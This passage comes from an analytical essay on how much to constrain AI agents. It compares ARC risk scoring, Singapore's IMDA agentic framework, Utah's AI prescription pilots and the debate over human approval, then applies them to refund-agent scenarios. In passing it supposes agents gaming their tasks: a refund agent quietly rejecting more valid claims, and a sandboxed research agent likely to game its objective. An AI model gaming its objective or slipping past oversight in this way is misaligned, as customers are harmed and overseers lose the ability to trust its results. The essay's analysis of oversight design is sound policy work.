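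The single-3 rule stops eleven low scores from hiding a serious one. For example, a decision-support agent that reads regulated data averages only 1.42 but is still rated high-risk. The drawback is that the tiers don't separate agents very well. Of the seven typical agents scored in the paper, four are high-risk, three are medium and none is low. Even a tool that only suggests code for a programmer to accept is rated medium.

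The scores are also hard to apply consistently. Under the rubric, an agent with full authority to execute transactions should get a 3 for authority. But the paper's own example of a transaction agent, a type that handles purchases, payments and claims, gets a 1 and ends up in the medium tier. The paper acknowledges that scoring is subjective.

ARC also differs from the model in that it doesn't multiply likelihood by harm. Under ARC, an agent that runs unsupervised in a sealed sandbox is automatically high-risk, even if it can't damage anything. ARC also isn't really a rule about openness, although it states that more autonomy demands more rigorous controls. Most of its dimensions concern what the agent can reach or damage, and none covers how vague the goal is or how hard the results are to check.

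Feng and colleagues, who devised the autonomy scale, propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" describing how an agent behaves. These could help a shop compare products, but a certificate would cover the agent rather than each task, and the shop might use the same agent to settle one complaint and to rewrite its returns policy.

### Rules based on reversibility and checking

Singapore's guidance comes closer to the model. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), treats risk as a function of impact and likelihood. Impact depends on factors such as the domain's tolerance for error, access to sensitive data and whether the agent's actions are easy to reverse. Likelihood depends on factors such as the task's complexity and the agent's autonomy, which IMDA describes here as whether the agent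 defines its whole workflow or follows a set procedure.

In the model, letting an agent choose its own path raises p but doesn't change L. A freer agent therefore needs tighter limits if its mistakes could do real harm, and hardly any if they couldn't. IMDA tells companies to weigh risks against benefits, but it has no comparable list of what makes a constraint burdensome. Following the framework is voluntary, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes, although companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

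IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions and for irreversible ones, such as payments and permanent deletions. It also recommends approval for atypical behaviour, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median. This trigger suits open-ended tasks because nobody has to list the dangerous actions beforehand. But it will miss an exploit that looks ordinary, such as rejecting a few more valid claims each week.

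One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company can turn these ideas into limits. Dayos, which sells business automation software, wanted an agent to handle its own internal IT requests. It scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores produced three tiers:

- **60% of requests**, such as password resets. The agent handles these without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection of them biweekly.
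- **30%**, such as diagnosing a failed connection between two systems. The agent investigates and proposes a fix, but an engineer has to approve it.
- **10%**, such as security changes and putting new software into live use. The agent doesn't touch these.

These tiers don't correspond to how open-ended the tasks are. The diagnostic work in the middle tier is probably the agent's most open-ended task, since it has to work out the cause of a problem from logs and connected systems. Dayos lets it investigate fairly freely but restricts what it can change. Deploying software to production can be a fixed routine, yet the agent isn't allowed to do it at all.

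Dayos may be too confident that everything in its lowest tier is reversible. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, the company can reset it again but can't take back what the impostor has already read.

Reversing a mistake also depends on someone noticing it. Suppose a refund agent wrongly rejects 10 valid claims a week, worth $50 each. If an audit every two weeks reliably finds the problem, the shop has at most $1,000 of claims to correct. If nobody looks for a year, the total is $26,000, and many of those customers will have stopped shopping there. A task that is reversible but hard to check may therefore need tighter limits than its reversibility suggests.

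Developers can also make an action more reversible. Safin and Balta recommend "write staging", in which the agent writes to a draft and a separate step makes the draft official. The shop could hold each refund for 24 hours before sending the money. Honest customers would wait an extra day, but if the hold halved the expected harm from a wrong payment, the best c in the model would fall by 0.69.

People don't always agree on what counts as reversible. IMDA lists sending communications among the irreversible actions. Safin and Balta describe a public office whose agent emails each incoming document to the right department, and they class this as reversible because the recipients can correct a mistake. Both seem right, because a mistaken email to a colleague is much easier to correct than one to a customer.

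### Loosening limits as evidence accumulates

Companies can also start with tight limits and relax them if the agent does well. Utah is trying this with medical prescriptions. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) describes a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues initial prescriptions for acne. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026).

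ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review every prescription before the patient receives it.
2. For up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the system has escalated.

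To move to the next stage, the system must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state has to approve the move in writing. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

These numbers can rule out frequent serious harm but not rare harm. If 100 patients have no serious adverse events, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. With 500 such patients, the upper limit falls to about 0.6%. That may be acceptable for acne creams, which the company calls low-risk, but it would be alarming for a drug that can kill. The agreement target is also weak because physicians who see the system's prescription before forming their own opinion may agree with it too readily.

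The last stage would be slow to detect a decline. If the system issued 300 prescriptions a month and 1% were wrong, the monthly sample of 30 would contain no wrong ones about 74% of the time. Reviewing every side effect helps, but it won't reveal a treatment that fails without causing side effects.

Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic, in which an AI system renews prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. Physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied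 that it vets each company's safety plan, consults specialists and monitors the pilot strictly.

Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objects to the design itself. In a letter to the state that predates the acne pilot, it warns that reviewing the AI closely at first and then letting it act independently makes human review "episodic rather than continuous". That is true of any rule based on track record, because the record is used to justify less review. The objection is strongest when the patients or the agent could change after close review ends, since a good record with one model is weak evidence about its replacement.

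The two pilots offer a rough test of the proposal. The acne system chooses a first treatment, which leaves more to the system than renewing one a doctor has already chosen. A rule based on openness would therefore be stricter with the acne system, while a rule based on stakes would be stricter with renewals, which involve more serious conditions. Utah required live review for 250 patients in the renewal pilot and 100 in the acne pilot, which fits the stakes rule better. But the acne pilot requires two physicians for each of those patients. Two pilots are also too few to establish the state's policy.

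Safin and Balta's public office also loosened its limits on the agent over time. At first, an expert could review each classification before the agent sent the document on. As accuracy improved, the office had experts review only the cases where the classifier's confidence was low.

The acne system and the document agent each do the same narrow job repeatedly, so hundreds of past cases are good evidence about the next one. An agent with a year to "reduce customer losses" produces only one case, and the following year's strategy may be nothing like it. A shop that loosens limits only when it has relevant evidence will therefore keep them tight for longer on open-ended tasks. This supports a modest form of the proposal, in which the limits are tighter because evidence is lacking.

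### Mandatory approval and full autonomy

The sharpest policy dispute is over how much a person must stay involved. Anthropic objects to requiring approval for every action because of the friction it creates. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, Anthropic would instead ask whether people can monitor an agent effectively and step in. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, makes a similar case against frequent prompts in the coding tool Cursor. Anthropic and Cursor's developer both benefit from fewer interruptions, but IMDA, which doesn't sell agents, also considers continuous human oversight of every workflow impractical at scale.

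On the other side, Mitchell and others argued in 2025 that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. As Safin and Balta summarize the argument, the risks to people rise steadily with an agent's autonomy, and semi-autonomous agents that keep meaningful human oversight offer a better balance of risk and benefit.

Rising risk alone doesn't justify a ban, because in the model a higher p justifies tighter limits only if k doesn't rise as fast. The case for a ban therefore depends on the claim that the risks outweigh the benefits. That claim is plausible for agents that can move money or alter official records. It is less plausible for Safin and Balta's program that scans new legislation, since approving each search would take a lot of work and prevent very little harm. However, if "fully autonomous" means free of any outside limit, that program isn't fully autonomous, because it can't write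 to any official record.

Many arrangements satisfy both positions. For example, an agent can work freely but stop before irreversible actions, with a person able to shut it down. It then doesn't need approval for every action, but it isn't fully autonomous either. Article 14 requires roughly this kind of control. The two sides still disagree about whether monitoring gives people real control, and the evidence should worry both. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command even when the software stopped and asked them. Someone watching a log without any prompt could easily do worse. Regulators could require companies to measure how many planted errors their reviewers catch, and let the companies decide how often reviewers step in.

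### The rules applied to refunds

The three refund tasks and two awkward cases show where the rules conflict. The first awkward case is a $40,000 refund under the fixed procedure of version (a). The second is a research task in which an agent has a month to find a better way to detect fraudulent claims. The agent works on a copy of old records in a sandbox with no network access, and the shop will test the result on claims the agent has never seen.

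| Task | Openness | Stakes and reversibility | Verifiability | Track record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Fixed steps, up to $200 | Loose | Loose | Loose | Loose after a few hundred cases |
| (a) Fixed steps, $40,000 | Loose | Tight | Loose | Tight, since large refunds are rare |
| (b) Free within one case, up to $200 | Medium | Loose | Medium | Loose, but after more cases |
| (c) "Reduce customer losses" | Tight | Tight | Tight | Tight, with no similar cases |
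| Fraud research in a sandbox | Tight | Loose | Loose | Tight, with no similar cases |

ARC would be little help in choosing between them, because it places all five tasks in the high-risk tier if nobody supervises the agent in real time.

The rules mostly give the same answer for the three original versions, because the more open-ended versions also have higher stakes and are harder to check. They give different answers for the additions. For the $40,000 refund, the openness rule is wrong, since one misread order could cost more than a year of small mistakes. The verifiability rule also misleads if "easy to check" becomes a reason not to check. A manager can compare the refund with the order in two minutes, so a tight constraint adds little work. Easy checking is a good reason to let the agent choose its method, provided someone does the check before the money is sent.

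Some invented figures for the model give a similar picture:

| Task | L | p | k | L·p/k | Best c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Fixed steps, up to $200 | $200 | 0.1% | $0.10 | 2 | 0.69 |
| (a) Fixed steps, $40,000 | $40,000 | 0.1% | $2 | 20 | 3.0 |
| (b) Free within one case, up to $200 | $200 | 2% | $1 | 4 | 1.4 |
| (c) "Reduce customer losses" | $500,000 | 20% | $2,000 | 50 | 3.9 |
| Fraud research in a sandbox | $500 | 30% | $200 | 0.75 | 0 |

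The research agent is the most likely to game its task, but it needs no further limits as long as the sandbox contains it, because the worst result is a month of wasted computing. This no longer applies once the shop starts using the new fraud detector on real customers, so the shop should check the detector carefully at that point.

Version (c) needs the tightest limits, and it may not be worth running at all. Even at the best value of c, the expected harm and lost usefulness add up to about $9,800, so the shop should go ahead only if it expects an unconstrained, honest agent to save more than that. In a trial on 1% of orders, the harm from a bad strategy would fall to about $5,000, and L·p to $1,000. The cost of restricting the agent would fall much less, because the restrictions could still rule out ideas that the shop would later apply to every order. If k stayed near $2,000, the best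 value of c within the trial would be zero. The shop could then let the agent experiment freely on those orders, as long as software kept it from touching the rest, and reserve its strictest review for the decision to extend a strategy to all orders.
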